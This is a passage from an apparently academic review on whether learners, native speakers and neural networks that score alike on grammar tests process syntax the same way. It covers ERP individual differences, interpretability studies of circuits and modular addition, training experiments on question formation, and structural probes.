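All these studies compare group averages, and an average can describe almost nobody in the group. Steinhauer and colleagues describe a study by Osterhout and colleagues that followed American students through their first year of French. After one month, the faster learners responded to agreement errors such as "Tu adorez" (for "Tu adores", "you adore") with an N400. After four months, the same students showed a small P600 instead, which grew as they improved. Steinhauer and colleagues include this shift in a sequence they propose for learners in general: no response, then an N400, then a P600, and finally the native pattern of an anterior negativity and a P600. If learners move through these stages at different speeds, a class in the middle of the course will contain some people with an N400 and others with a P600.

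Native speakers vary in the same way, so the variation cannot simply be a matter of incomplete learning. In 2014 Tanner and van Hell reported that monolingual English speakers ranged from those who responded to grammatical errors mainly with an N400 to those who responded mainly with a P600. To place each person on this range they used a response dominance index:

RDI = [(P600ᵤ − P600ᵍ) − (N400ᵍ − N400ᵤ)] / √2

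Each term is a person's mean voltage in the time window of that component, after ungrammatical (ᵤ) or grammatical (ᵍ) words. The first difference is the size of the P600 effect, and the second is the size of the N400 effect, with the order reversed because the N400 is negative. The index is positive when the P600 effect is larger and negative when the N400 effect is larger. If each person's P600 effect is plotted against their N400 effect, dividing by √2 makes the index the distance from the line where the two effects are equal.

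Two invented participants, Ana and Ben, judge every sentence correctly. In the N400 window, Ana's voltage is 1.0 microvolts after grammatical words and −2.0 after ungrammatical ones, an effect of 3.0. In the P600 window, her voltages are 2.0 and 2.5, an effect of 0.5. Her index is (0.5 − 3.0)/√2, or about −1.8. Ben's voltages are 1.0 and 0.5 in the N400 window and 2.0 and 5.0 in the P600 window, so his index is (3.0 − 0.5)/√2, or about +1.8. Their N400 and P600 effects both average 1.75. A researcher who looked only at these averages would see an N400 followed by an equally large P600 and might infer that people process errors in two stages, although neither Ana nor Ben shows that pattern.

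Averaging may even create a component. When Tanner and van Hell averaged across all their participants, they found a LAN followed by a P600, supposedly the typical native response. They argue that the LAN came from overlap between different people's responses. Some participants had an N400 over the centre and back of the head. Others had a P600 that was stronger on the right and cancelled the negativity there, leaving a negativity on the left in the average. If this happens often, a LAN in a group of native speakers is an unreliable standard for judging learners, and a learner group may lack one only because it has a different mixture of responders.

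A different mix of people in each group could also produce the kind of result that matched-group studies report. Suppose two groups of 20 are equally accurate, but the first has 15 people like Ana and five like Ben, and the second has five like Ana and 15 like Ben. The average N400 and P600 effects are about 2.4 and 1.1 microvolts in the first group, and about 1.1 and 2.4 in the second. The groups would seem to process the errors differently, even though each contains both kinds of responder. Mueller and colleagues and Morgan-Short and colleagues based their conclusions on group averages, which cannot distinguish a change in everyone's response from a change in how many people respond in each way.

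## Proofs and small networks in which the same outputs come from different mechanisms

Researchers can read every activation in an artificial network and alter any connection, whereas those who study the brain have to infer what it does with a sentence from voltages at the scalp. If the network is small enough, researchers can also prove that two mechanisms give the same output. Some differences between such mechanisms are only relabelling, while others amount to different algorithms.

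### Changes inside a network that leave its output alone

Like attention heads, two hidden neurons (neurons between the input and the output) in the same layer can swap places, along with their incoming and outgoing weights (the strengths of their connections), without changing the network's output. If neuron 1 was active after singular subjects and neuron 2 after plural ones, a researcher who lists the active neurons after the swap will find neuron 1 active after plural subjects. Ten neurons in a layer can be arranged in 3,628,800 orders, all of which compute the same function.

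Other changes are almost as trivial. Many networks use ReLU neurons, which pass on their total input if it is positive and otherwise output zero. Doubling the incoming weights of such a neuron and halving its outgoing weights changes its activation but not the network's output. Replacing one neuron with two copies, each with half the original outgoing weights, also leaves the output unchanged, but it increases the count of active neurons.

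To avoid these problems, researchers often ignore individual neurons and ask which inputs produce similar patterns of activation across the whole layer. Swapping neurons doesn't affect those similarities. However, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, prove that the similarities can also vary while the function stays the same. They study linear networks with two layers of weights, W₁ and W₂. An input x produces hidden activations W₁x, and the output is W₂W₁x. For any invertible matrix Q,

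W₂W₁ = (W₂Q⁻¹)(QW₁)

so the first layer can apply Q to the activations and the second layer can undo it. Suppose two words produce the hidden activations (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their similarity, measured by multiplying matching entries and adding the results, is 0. If the first layer now adds the second neuron's activation to the first neuron's, the patterns become (1, 0) and (1, 1), and their similarity rises to 1. The second layer can subtract what the first one added, so the output is the same as before.

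A network's hidden activations can take almost any form without changing its outputs. Braun and colleagues found weights that perfectly solve a task of placing items in a hierarchy while producing hidden activations that form the shape of an elephant when plotted. Networks can also compute different functions with the same hidden activations, because changing only the second layer changes the function but not those activations.

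Networks that keep their activations and output weights as small as the task allows are an exception. The training data fully determine how similar their activations are for different inputs, so these similarities are the same in any two such networks. These networks also best tolerate random disturbances to their weights. However, a network can tolerate noisy inputs or generalise well to new data without keeping its activations and output weights this small.

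Braun and colleagues also studied a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden neurons that classified handwritten digits. They reshaped its activations into a picture of two elephants without changing any of its answers on the training set. However, they had to engineer that result. Ordinary training from small random weights had produced similarities that reflected the task, so trained networks may resemble each other more than the theory requires. But if two language models with equal scores on a grammar test have different activations, the difference could still have no bearing on their answers.

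### A pair of networks that no input-output test can separate

The preprint by He and colleagues describes two networks whose wiring differs more deeply. Each has four units that are either on or off and make random errors. In the recurrent network, each unit reads the other three and switches on if an odd number of them are on. In the feed-forward chain, each unit after the first copies the one before it. The experimenter sets unit 1 and reads the output two steps later, from unit 1 of the recurrent network or unit 3 of the chain.

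In the recurrent network, the input reaches units 2, 3 and 4 in the first step, and all three feed back to unit 1 in the second. The input therefore counts three times towards the final odd-or-even check. The starting state of each other unit counts twice and cancels out, so without errors the output would always equal the input. The four units are correct 78%, 80%, 83% and 85% of the time. If we convert each reliability p to 2p − 1, which is 0 for a coin toss and 1 for a perfect unit, the effect of the errors is a simple product:

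- recurrent network: 0.56 × 0.60 × 0.66 × 0.70 = 0.155
- chain, with two links that copy correctly 69.7% of the time: 0.394 × 0.394 = 0.155

In both networks the output matches the input with probability (1 + 0.155)/2, or about 57.8%, whatever state the other units started in. Running more trials only makes the estimate of that percentage more precise, so it can't reveal which network produced the data.

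Recording inside the networks distinguishes them. After one step, unit 2 of the chain depends only on unit 1, while unit 2 of the recurrent network also depends on units 3 and 4. Even with a sensor that is wrong 10% of the time, it takes about 17 trials of recording a single interior unit to reach odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the right network, or about four trials if all four units are recorded.

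The two networks match only at this delay, so an experimenter who read the output after one step or three could tell them apart from behaviour alone. He and colleagues also prove that, for any chosen delay, every recurrent network of this type has a feed-forward counterpart that behaves the same at that delay. The counterpart contains a separate copy of every unit for each time step, so four units running for two steps become 12. Behaviour at a fixed delay therefore can't establish that a network has feedback.

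Internal recordings can also fail to distinguish mechanisms. The preprint's main test case is integrated information, a measure of how much a system's parts constrain one another, which one theory equates with consciousness. If one of four units goes unrecorded, networks whose integrated information ranges from 0 to 1.13 bits can produce identical data after one step. Intervening on the hidden unit, or recording the other three later, can reveal the difference.

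### How much evidence a claim about mechanism needs

He and colleagues generalise from such cases with a quantity they call information distance. Suppose a researcher wants to establish that a network has some internal property. Many other mechanisms lack the property, and one of them would produce data most like the data from the real network. The information distance, D*, measures how much evidence an average trial provides against that closest rival when the researcher chooses the most informative mix of experiments. In symbols,

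D*(θ) = max_w inf_θ′ Σₐ wₐ KL(Pₐ(θ) ‖ Pₐ(θ′))

Here θ is the real mechanism, θ′ is any mechanism that would make the claim false, and wₐ is the share of trials spent on experiment a. Pₐ gives the probabilities of that experiment's outcomes. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average logarithm of the ratio between an outcome's probability under θ and its probability under θ′.

If D* is zero, no amount of data of that kind can establish the claim. Otherwise, a procedure that wrongly asserts the claim with probability at most α, and is sure to assert it eventually when it is true, needs on average at least

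log(1/α) / D*

trials. For α = 0.05, the numerator is about 3. A distance of 0.1 per trial means at least 30 trials, and a distance of 0.001 means at least 3,000. He and colleagues prove that an experimenter who doesn't know the mechanism in advance can approach this minimum as α gets smaller.

The same reasoning applies to a grammar test. The distance between the first-noun rule and the head rule is zero if the test contains only sentences like "the key to the cabinets is", and becomes positive when "behind the desks the key is" is added. But if two mechanisms assign the same probabilities to every sentence, the researcher has to examine the models' internal computations to tell them apart.

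### Circuit size in trained networks

He and colleagues also examined networks that had learned from data. They trained 30 recurrent networks, each with six hidden units, to report whether a binary sequence contained an odd or even number of ones. There are only 64 sequences of the chosen length, and every network got all of them right.

To find which hidden units encoded the answer, the researchers used interchange interventions. The network read the start of one sequence, the base, and separately the start of another, the donor. The researchers replaced some of the hidden units' base activations with those from the donor, then let the network read an ending shared by both sequences. The intervention succeeded if the network gave the correct output for the donor. The researchers define circuit size as the number of units in the smallest set that succeeds more often than a chosen threshold.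 At a threshold of 90%, ten networks had a circuit size of two, nineteen had a circuit size of three, and one had a circuit size of four.

They then applied this method to attention heads in six language models with the GPT-2 small architecture, using indirect-object identification as the task. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should prefer "Mary". The task requires tracking who has already appeared in the sentence. It does not test grammaticality, since "John" would also be grammatical. The donor prompt repeated the other name, and the researchers swapped heads only at the last word.

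| Model | Task accuracy | Success of best pair of heads | Success of best three heads | Heads needed at 90% | Heads needed at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 99.6% | 46.6% | 90.5% | 3 | 4 |
| Seed 21 | 99.2% | 96.3% | 99.7% | 2 | 2 |
| Seed 49 | 98.9% | 90.7% | 99.2% | 2 | 3 |
| Seed 81 | 99.7% | 97.5% | 99.9% | 2 | 2 |
| Seed 343 | 99.5% | 90.5% | 99.0% | 2 | 3 |
| Seed 777 | 99.8% | 95.6% | 99.7% | 2 | 2 |

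At the 90% threshold, GPT-2 small needs three heads and the other five models need two, but this difference is not evidence about seeds because the models were also trained differently. OpenAI trained GPT-2 small, while a Stanford project trained the other five with its own recipe and a different scaling of attention. Those five differ from one another only in seed. Their circuit sizes match at 90% but differ at 95%, because the best pair of heads in two of them falls short of that threshold.

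The count can also change within a single model. In the second half of training, the success rate of the best pair in the seed 21 model fell from 95.8% to 93.7% and eventually rose to 96.3%. The model's circuit size at the 95% threshold therefore went from two to three and back to two, while task accuracy stayed between 98.5% and 99.2%. It would be odd to conclude from this that the model had adopted a new algorithm and then dropped it.

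Each of the five seed models has exactly one pair of heads that passes 90%, and no two models have the same pair. But the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so the models differ less than this suggests. In four of them, one head is in layer 8 and the other in layer 10, and in the fifth they are in layers 8 and 9. The models may well be doing much the same thing in similar layers.

Circuit size depends on how the network divides the work among its heads, though not on how the heads are numbered. If two identical heads replaced one, each with half its effect, a researcher would probably have to swap both to change the answer. So circuits of different sizes differ in their components, but they may or may not differ in algorithm. The counted heads also do only part of the task. In GPT-2 small, all three belong to a group that steers the model away from the repeated name, and earlier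 research found that other heads then copy the right name to the output.

Such comparisons are unreliable near the threshold when they use few prompts. When the best set of heads fell half a percentage point short, testing every candidate set on 100 prompts wrongly identified a passing set 38% of the time. With 2,000 prompts, this happened 16% of the time. The number of interventions needed for a reliable answer rises steeply as the success rate approaches the threshold. Confirming that two heads suffice in the seed 81 model, where the success rate was 97.5%, took a median of 391 interventions. Confirming that three suffice in GPT-2 small, where it was 90.5%, took 93,916.

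He and colleagues also audited seven instruction-tuned models with up to 7.6 billion parameters. They wrote down each claim and its expected cost before testing it, and confirmed 220 of 223 claims. Three Qwen2.5 models recalled the capitals of countries with at least 99.9% accuracy, but at the 90% threshold the 1.5-billion-parameter model needed two heads, while the smaller and larger models each needed three. None of these audits tested grammar, and applying the results to the largest systems of 2026 would be extrapolation.

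### Two algorithms for adding on a clock

Counting components doesn't show what they compute. Researchers have worked out the steps in enough detail to identify two algorithms for modular addition, which wraps around as on a clock, where three hours after ten is one. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small Transformers to add numbers modulo 59. A standard Transformer used an algorithm now known as the Clock, which Nanda and colleagues had already described. A Transformer whose attention was held constant used a different algorithm, which the paper names the Pizza.

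The Clock and the Pizza both place the numbers around a circle. To add 10 and 3 on a 12-hour dial, start with their positions, 300° and 90°. The Clock adds the angles to get 390°, which is the same as 30°, the position of 1. The Pizza takes the midpoint of the straight line between the two numbers, which is at 15° as seen from the center. Doubling that angle also gives 30°. Adding angles requires the network to multiply its inputs, which attention makes possible. The Pizza needs only an operation like taking an absolute value, which is easy for ReLU neurons.

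The two algorithms also give each possible answer c a different score. With w as the angle between neighbouring numbers,

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor in the Pizza's score is the distance of the midpoint from the centre of the circle. It doesn't depend on c, so the same answer usually scores highest, but its margin over the other answers changes. On the 12-hour dial, 6 + 7 and 10 + 3 both make 1. The Clock gives the right answer a score of 1 both times, while the Pizza gives it 0.97 for 6 + 7 and only 0.26 for 10 + 3. For numbers directly opposite each other, such as 1 and 7, the midpoint is the centre of the circle and every answer scores zero. The trained networks compensate by using several circles with the numbers in different orders.

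The Pizza and Clock networks learned to give the same answers but did not compute the same function, so someone with access to their scores could distinguish the algorithms without looking inside. Zhong and colleagues measured how much the score of the right answer varied among pairs of numbers the same distance apart, relative to its variation overall. The result was 0.17 for the Pizza network and 0.85 for the Clock network. When they kept only three circles of the input representation, the Clock network still got every sum right, while the Pizza network's accuracy fell to 91.4%.

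Whether the Clock and the Pizza are different algorithms depends on how much detail the description includes. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both are ways of carrying out one algorithm, an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For example, 8 is the only whole number from 0 to 14 that leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3 and remainder 3 when divided by 5. In the networks, each group of neurons favours a set of roughly evenly spaced answers, and only the right answer is in every group's set.

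*Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that Zhong and colleagues established the Pizza's angle-doubling step by checking the output for every possible input, which leaves open how the neurons do the doubling. Two Pizza networks could therefore also differ in how they double the angle.

### Defining and testing "the same interpretation"

Researchers have to choose a level of description before they can say whether two networks work alike. Sun and Toneva (2026) build this choice into a formal definition of equivalence in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*. An interpretation is a simplified causal description of how a network does a task, and an implementation is any network that fits the description. Two interpretations are equivalent if they have the same implementations.

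If the description is as detailed as the network itself, any change to the network's weights makes a new mechanism. If the description is only "gives these outputs", all networks with those outputs have the same mechanism by definition. Useful descriptions lie between these extremes, and the definition doesn't determine which one a linguist should choose.

Sun and Toneva's test, Congruity, doesn't require anyone to work out the algorithm. It starts with two models and makes variants of each by altering components that play no part in the task, so that each variant keeps its parent's interpretation. It then checks whether a model's activations are closer to those of its own variant or to those of the other model. Closeness here means how well a linear formula can predict one set of activations from the other, in both directions. If q is the proportion of comparisons in which the model's own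 variant is at least as close, the score is

Congruity = 1 − |2q − 1|

A score of 1 means the other model is as close as the variant half the time, so comparing activations can't distinguish the two. If the variant is always closer, q is 1 and the score is 0.

The researchers checked the test on networks whose algorithms they knew. They wrote six programs that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four programs sort the list and two look for duplicates by counting. They made 100 Transformers from each program, all at least 96% accurate. Congruity was high between networks built from the same program. It averaged 0.43 among the sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting programs, so it reflected how much the algorithms differed even though the networks performed almost equally well.

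Sun and Toneva also measured congruity on indirect-object identification in models from the GPT-2 and Pythia families. Earlier circuit studies had found one mechanism in GPT-2 small and medium and a different one in Pythia models of all sizes. Congruity averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. The high scores between separately trained models of different sizes are reassuring, because the similarity between a model and its variants might have depended on the weights they mostly share. But models in the same family also share a design and training data, which could make their activations similar regardless of the task. Two of the smaller Pythia models were also unexpectedly close to GPT-2 models, and Sun and Toneva only speculate about why.

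The mathematical case for using activations depends on the level of description as well. Sun and Toneva prove that

d(A₁, A₂) ≤ κ₁ + κ₂ + d(R₁, R₂) + error terms

where d(A₁, A₂) is the distance between the interpretations and d(R₁, R₂) is the distance between the models' activations. Each κ measures how much the implementations of one interpretation can differ among themselves. For a very abstract description the κ terms are large, so two models can have similar activations without the bound guaranteeing similar interpretations. A second result gives a lower bound, which says that sufficiently different activations imply different interpretations. Both results assume, among other things, that a linear formula can approximately recover the model's output from the activations at each layer.

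The experiment closest to grammar compared how GPT-2 labels words by part of speech after seeing examples with how it predicts the next word of ordinary text. Congruity between the two tasks was 0.48 overall. It was higher when the next item was a closing bracket or sentence-final punctuation, which Sun and Toneva expected to depend mostly on syntax, but not when it was an article or preposition, which they expected to depend more on meaning. This fits their account, but the division between syntactic and other predictions is rough, because choosing between "a" and "an" or between "at" and "into" also depends on grammar and on the particular words nearby.

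## Training experiments in which models agree on familiar sentences and part on new ones

Researchers can deliberately create the kind of ambiguity that lets a first-noun rule pass an agreement test. They train networks from scratch on sentences that fit two rules, one based on word order and one on sentence structure, and check that the networks can handle more sentences of the same types. Then they test the networks on sentences for which the rules give different answers.

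The usual task is to turn an English statement into a yes/no question by moving an auxiliary verb, such as "does" or "can", to the front. Linguists have long argued about how children learn which auxiliary to move, since simple questions fit more than one rule. The correct main-auxiliary rule moves the auxiliary of the main clause, while a first-auxiliary rule moves whichever auxiliary comes first in the sentence.

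In "My walrus that does sing can laugh", the first auxiliary is "does", so the first-auxiliary rule moves it to the front and produces "Does my walrus that sing can laugh?" To apply the main-auxiliary rule, a model has to treat "my walrus that does sing" as a single unit, the subject, and move the auxiliary that follows it to the front, producing "Can my walrus that does sing laugh?"

| Statement | First-auxiliary rule | Main-auxiliary rule (correct) |
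|---|---|---|
| My walrus can laugh | Can my walrus laugh? | Can my walrus laugh? |
| My walrus can see the dogs that do sing | Can my walrus see the dogs that do sing? | Can my walrus see the dogs that do sing? |
| My walrus that does sing can laugh | Does my walrus that sing can laugh? | Can my walrus that does sing laugh? |

The training examples for forming questions use only statements like those in the first two rows. Most of these experiments use a dataset that McCoy and colleagues built, in which the auxiliaries are all forms of "do". *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks* (2025) uses the same design to compare network architectures, and reports that each task has 100,000 training examples and 10,000 test sentences that fit only the structural rule. A network that always follows the first-auxiliary rule scores 100% on familiar types of sentence and 0% on the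 new type, while one that always follows the main-auxiliary rule scores 100% on both.

### How training decides between the rules

Two studies from 2024 examined what makes a network learn one rule or the other. In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis trained small Transformers with 50 different seeds to form questions and to copy some statements unchanged. Copying doesn't reveal which auxiliary moves in a question, so the copied statements could include centre embedding, in which a clause comes between the subject and its verb, as in "my walrus that does sing can laugh".

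Every network scored 100% on familiar questions. When the copied statements contained no centre embedding, or there were no statements to copy, none of the 50 seeds learned the main-auxiliary rule. When every copied statement contained centre embedding, the networks strongly favoured the rule. Qin and colleagues argue that predicting the words of a centre-embedded statement requires the network to keep track of the main subject across a clause of varying length, which is hard to do by word order alone. On this account, the networks became sensitive to structure by copying statements and then applied that sensitivity to questions.

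The researchers found a similar effect in a task closer to a grammaticality judgement, in which networks changed past-tense sentences to the present. For "My zebra behind the peacocks smiled", the network should choose "smiles" to agree with "zebra", but agreement with the nearest noun, "peacocks", would give "smile". In the training sentences the two nouns were always both singular or both plural, so agreement with either one gave the right verb. With centre embedding in only 5% of training sentences, most networks scored below chance on new sentences like the zebra example. As the proportion rose to half, most networks learned to make the verb agree with the subject.

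The training objective also affects which rule a network learns. *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) compared five objectives on the same kinds of ambiguous data. In language modelling, the network learns to predict every word, including those in the original statement. The other objectives train it only on the answer, or on part of it. Nearly all the networks scored close to 100% on familiar sentences, but only language modelling consistently led to the structural rule. On English questions, networks trained with language modelling averaged 76% on the new sentences, while the best alternative reached 60%. This fits Qin and colleagues' explanation, because a network that never has to predict the statement benefits less from learning its structure.

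### Seeds that settle on different rules

Ahuja and colleagues' networks averaged 76% on the new sentences, but scores varied widely between seeds. Some networks reached 100% and others scored much lower, although all had the same architecture and training data.

Qin and colleagues studied such differences by mixing centre-embedded statements with right-branching ones, in which the extra clause comes at the end, as in "My walrus can see the dogs that do sing". When one kind made up nearly all of the copied statements, most seeds learned the same rule. With a more even mixture, such as 10% right-branching statements, some seeds settled on the main-auxiliary rule, some on the first-auxiliary rule, and some never settled. In the unsettled seeds, accuracy on new sentences rose and fell during training while accuracy on familiar ones stayed constant. A researcher who tested one of these networks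 at two points in training could conclude that it followed two different rules.

Among the stable runs, final accuracy on the new sentences was close to either 0% or 100%. This is partly expected, because accuracy has less room to fluctuate near either end of the scale. But networks trained on very few sentence structures were also stable, even though they followed neither rule consistently, so stability does not guarantee an extreme score.

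To study the effect of variety, Qin and colleagues changed the number of distinct syntax trees in the copied statements. "My unicorn loves her rabbit" and "Your zebra eats some apples" have the same tree, so adding one to the other doesn't increase diversity by this measure. With centre-embedded statements, the results were as follows:

| Distinct trees | Typical result |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 5 | Stable, but the network applies the main-auxiliary rule only to structures it has seen |
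| 5 to 20 | Unstable, with different results for different seeds |
| 50 or more | Stable, and the network applies the main-auxiliary rule to new structures |

The same three ranges appeared when 99% of the copied statements were right-branching, except that high diversity then led networks to learn the first-auxiliary rule. So the proportion of centre embedding largely determined which rule a network learned, and the variety of structures determined whether it learned a general rule.

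Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, used the same procedure to train 79 networks that differed essentially only in random seed. All answered familiar questions perfectly, but on new ones they again formed two clusters, one for each rule. These networks have about 19 million parameters and a vocabulary of 71 words. Qin and colleagues caution that findings from such controlled settings may not generalise to larger models.

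### Two rules inside one network

Ahuja and colleagues found evidence that a single network can contain subnetworks for both rules, although we have so far treated each network as having only one rule at a time. They searched for sets of attention heads that can do the task when the other heads are switched off. The search did not change the remaining weights.

They ran the search on a network partway through training, when it scored 30% on the new questions. One subset of its 48 heads scored 100% on these questions. Another scored 0% on them but 100% on familiar ones, as a network following the first-auxiliary rule would. In networks they tracked from the start of training, the first-auxiliary subnetwork appeared after about 6,000 steps and the main-auxiliary subnetwork after about 9,000. By then the full network still got only 5% of the new questions right. They could still find both subnetworks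 for most of the rest of training, even after the full network began to favour the main-auxiliary rule.

A set of 48 heads has about 280 trillion subsets, so perhaps a search can find one for almost any behaviour. Two controls make this less likely. The search failed on networks with random weights, although this is a weak test because such networks can't do the task. In a better test, the researchers added 10,000 examples that fit only the main-auxiliary rule to the training data. The search then found no first-auxiliary subnetwork with any of the 128 combinations of settings they tried. Networks seem to form both subnetworks only when the training data fit both rules.

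The search also found neither subnetwork in models with one head per layer, even though these models averaged about 70% on the new questions. Ahuja and colleagues do not explain why. The search may have been too coarse, since a six-layer model with one head per layer has only 64 subsets of heads to try.

These results make it hard to speak of a single mechanism by which a network forms questions. On familiar sentences both subnetworks give the same answer, so one can't tell from the output how much each contributes. Two networks could contain both subnetworks and differ only in how strongly each affects the output. Whether they have the same mechanism would then depend on whether "same" means having the same subnetworks or also having them with the same relative influence. A claim about mechanism should at least specify the kind of sentence and the point in training. It also needs evidence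 from the intact network, because a subset of heads that can do a task alone may do something else when the other heads are active.

### Models trained on ordinary text

Ordinary text contains sentences that distinguish the rules, so researchers must remove them to recreate the ambiguity. In *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?*, Yamaguchi, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) removed Wikipedia sentences with a noun phrase between the subject and verb, and deeply embedded sentences. They trained models with the GPT-2 small architecture on one corpus and then on filtered English text. When the first corpus was also filtered English, the models scored 56.0% on a test of English agreement, where guessing gives 50%. When half of the first corpus consisted of English sentences that distinguish the rules, the models scored 61.5%. Such sentences in German raised the score by only 1.7 points, and those in Japanese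 by 0.5.

Unlike the stable networks in the artificial experiments, these models did not come close to following either rule consistently. The benefit of informative sentences also disappeared when the two corpora shared no vocabulary, even if both were in English. This suggests that the knowledge the models carried over was at least partly tied to particular words. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) likewise found only weak learning from text without direct evidence for the rules it tested. Its models formed questions with above-chance accuracy, but their accuracy on some types of relative clause remained close to chance even after 100 million words of training.

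Earlier work on ordinary text compared models by perplexity, a measure of how well they predict words. A perplexity of 50 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 50 equally likely words. In *A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models*, Hu, Gauthier and colleagues (2020) trained several kinds of model on newspaper text and gave them 34 sets of grammar tests. When trained on 42 million words, LSTMs had a perplexity of 57, compared with 70 for a type of model that also learned from syntax trees, but the models that learned from trees did better on grammar overall. Their GPT-2 models had both the lowest perplexity and high grammar scores, but used a vocabulary of word fragments taken from the original GPT-2, which was trained on far more text. In preliminary tests with whole words instead, perplexity remained good but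 grammar scores fell sharply.

*Structural Guidance for Transformer Language Models* (Qian, Naseem and colleagues, 2021) made a cleaner comparison by using the same architecture and word fragments throughout. Models trained only on words scored 66.5% on the grammar tests, while two versions that also learned to predict syntax trees scored 72.3% and 74.8%. Perplexity was very similar, although the researchers had to approximate it for the models that predicted trees. A grammar test depends on relatively few words, so a model can improve on it without much change in its average prediction. Because their grammar scores differed, these models are not examples of models that judge grammar alike but process syntax differently.

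Models that differ only in seed can also assign different probabilities to the same text. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) compared five seeds at each of five sizes of Pythia model, from 14 to 410 million parameters. They measured the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the models' predictions, which is 0 for identical predictions. The divergence can be large even when two models rank the same word first. If "is" and "are" are the only options and two models give "is" probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99, the divergence is about 1.1, averaged over both directions. If the probabilities are 0.51 and 0.49 instead, the models rank different verbs first, but the divergence is only 0.0008.

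Early in training, models with different seeds became more alike as they learned how common each word was. Between about steps 256 and 2,000, they diverged as they began to use context. The larger models then slowly converged again, while the smallest ended training about as far apart as they had started. All of them kept getting better at predicting text, so models can improve at the same task while becoming less similar. The pattern on BLiMP was broadly the same.

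Predictions converged more for function words, such as "the" and "of", than for nouns, adjectives and verbs. English marks agreement mostly on verbs, but two models could predict different verbs and still match on whether the verb is singular or plural. If the trend with size continued, different training runs of the largest systems of 2026 would give similar probabilities, but the models tested had at most 410 million parameters.

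### Matched only on the first test

If two networks match on the first test, but on the second one produces "Does my walrus that sing can laugh?" and the other produces "Can my walrus that does sing laugh?", they compute different functions. The ambiguous-data experiments therefore don't provide a pair of models that judge all sentences alike but process them differently. Two networks that both pass the second test may still differ on other sentences. For example, one might apply the main-auxiliary rule to every structure, and the other only to the structures in its training data.

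Every test is finite, so when researchers call two models or two groups of people matched, they can only mean matched on certain sentences. This seems to be a practical problem for anyone deciding whether to rely on a model, because a tie on one test is a poor reason to expect a tie on different kinds of sentence. The natural remedy is to test those sentences too, but it is hard to know which to include, because a researcher has to think of a rival rule that a model might be using before writing sentences that would expose it.

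Li and colleagues trained 270 small Transformers to classify strings of parentheses. The networks could classify the training strings correctly either by comparing the numbers of opening and closing parentheses or by checking that they were properly nested. The two rules give different answers for "())(", which has equal numbers of each but is not properly nested. Some networks followed neither rule on such strings and judged them by the first symbol alone. They could not have done this on familiar strings, because they were at least 99% accurate on those, and the first-symbol rule would have failed on half of the incorrect ones. The researchers suspect that the first-symbol rule was left over from early training and that the networks suppressed it only on familiar strings.

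The reply is therefore less helpful for explaining how models process the sentences on which they agree, because new sentences can trigger a computation that a network doesn't use on familiar ones. To find out whether two networks already differ on familiar sentences, researchers have to look inside them while they process those sentences.

Li and colleagues searched their 79 question-forming networks for an attention head that drew heavily on the main auxiliary just before the network produced a familiar question. Their figures imply that 45 of the 59 networks with such a head mostly followed the main-auxiliary rule on new sentences, compared with eight of the 20 without one. The networks' internal activity on familiar sentences, which they all got right, therefore gave some indication of how each would handle new ones. But having such a head doesn't show which rule a network follows, because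 the main auxiliary in familiar sentences is also the first auxiliary, and a network following the first-auxiliary rule could attend to the same word.

These heads also did not appear to produce the behaviour they predicted. When the researchers removed the heads' distinctive attention patterns, average performance on new questions changed by less than one percentage point. In the parentheses task, one type of head was more common in networks that followed the nesting rule, but removing its attention pattern made those networks follow the rule more often. An internal difference can therefore help predict which rule a network will follow even if that difference plays no part in carrying out the rule or works against it.

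## Comparisons of activations by syntactic probes and similarity measures

Li and colleagues knew in advance what kind of attention head to look for in their question-forming networks. But researchers often don't know where a model encodes grammatical information, so they compare activations more broadly. One method trains a probe, a small model that predicts a chosen property, such as a parse tree, from a network's activations. Another measures how similar two networks' activations are overall. Both methods observe a network without changing its computation.

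### Reading a parse tree from activations

John Hewitt and Christopher Manning introduced the best-known probe for syntax, the structural probe, in 2019. It looks for a dependency tree, a diagram that links each word to the word it depends on. The tree for "the keys to the cabinet rust" has five links:

- the – keys
- keys – rust
- cabinet – keys
- to – cabinet
- the – cabinet

The distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them. "Cabinet" is next to "rust" but two links away, because the path goes through "keys".

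The probe multiplies the model's vector for each word, h, by a matrix B, which projects it into a smaller space. Training adjusts B until squared distances in that space come as close as possible to distances in the tree, by minimising

Σ_S (1/|S|²) Σᵢⱼ | d(i, j) − ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² |

Here d(i, j) is the number of links between words i and j, and |S| is the number of words in sentence S. The same B has to work for every sentence.

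Suppose the probe places "keys" at (0, 0), "cabinet" at (1, 0) and "rust" at (0, 1). The squared distance from "keys" to each of the other two is 1, and the squared distance between "cabinet" and "rust" is 2, as in the tree. A procedure then recovers the links by joining the closest pair of words, then the next closest, and so on, skipping any link that would close a loop. If the probe placed "rust" at (0.8, 0.7) instead, its squared distance would be 0.53 from "cabinet" and 1.13 from "keys", so the procedure would attach the verb to the wrong noun. If the other four links were correct, the probe would still score 80% despite missing the link that agreement depends on.

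Real probes make this kind of error. In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025), Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues tested structural probes on BERT-large, an older model, and on two models with seven billion parameters. Adverbs between the subject and its verb, as in "The mouse quickly and silently moves", lowered accuracy on the subject-verb link by about 40 percentage points at a distance of only three words. A noun next to the verb, like "cat" in "The mouse by the cat moves", also misled the probes. In very deeply nested parts of sentences from the web, the probes did no better than distances between the raw activations.

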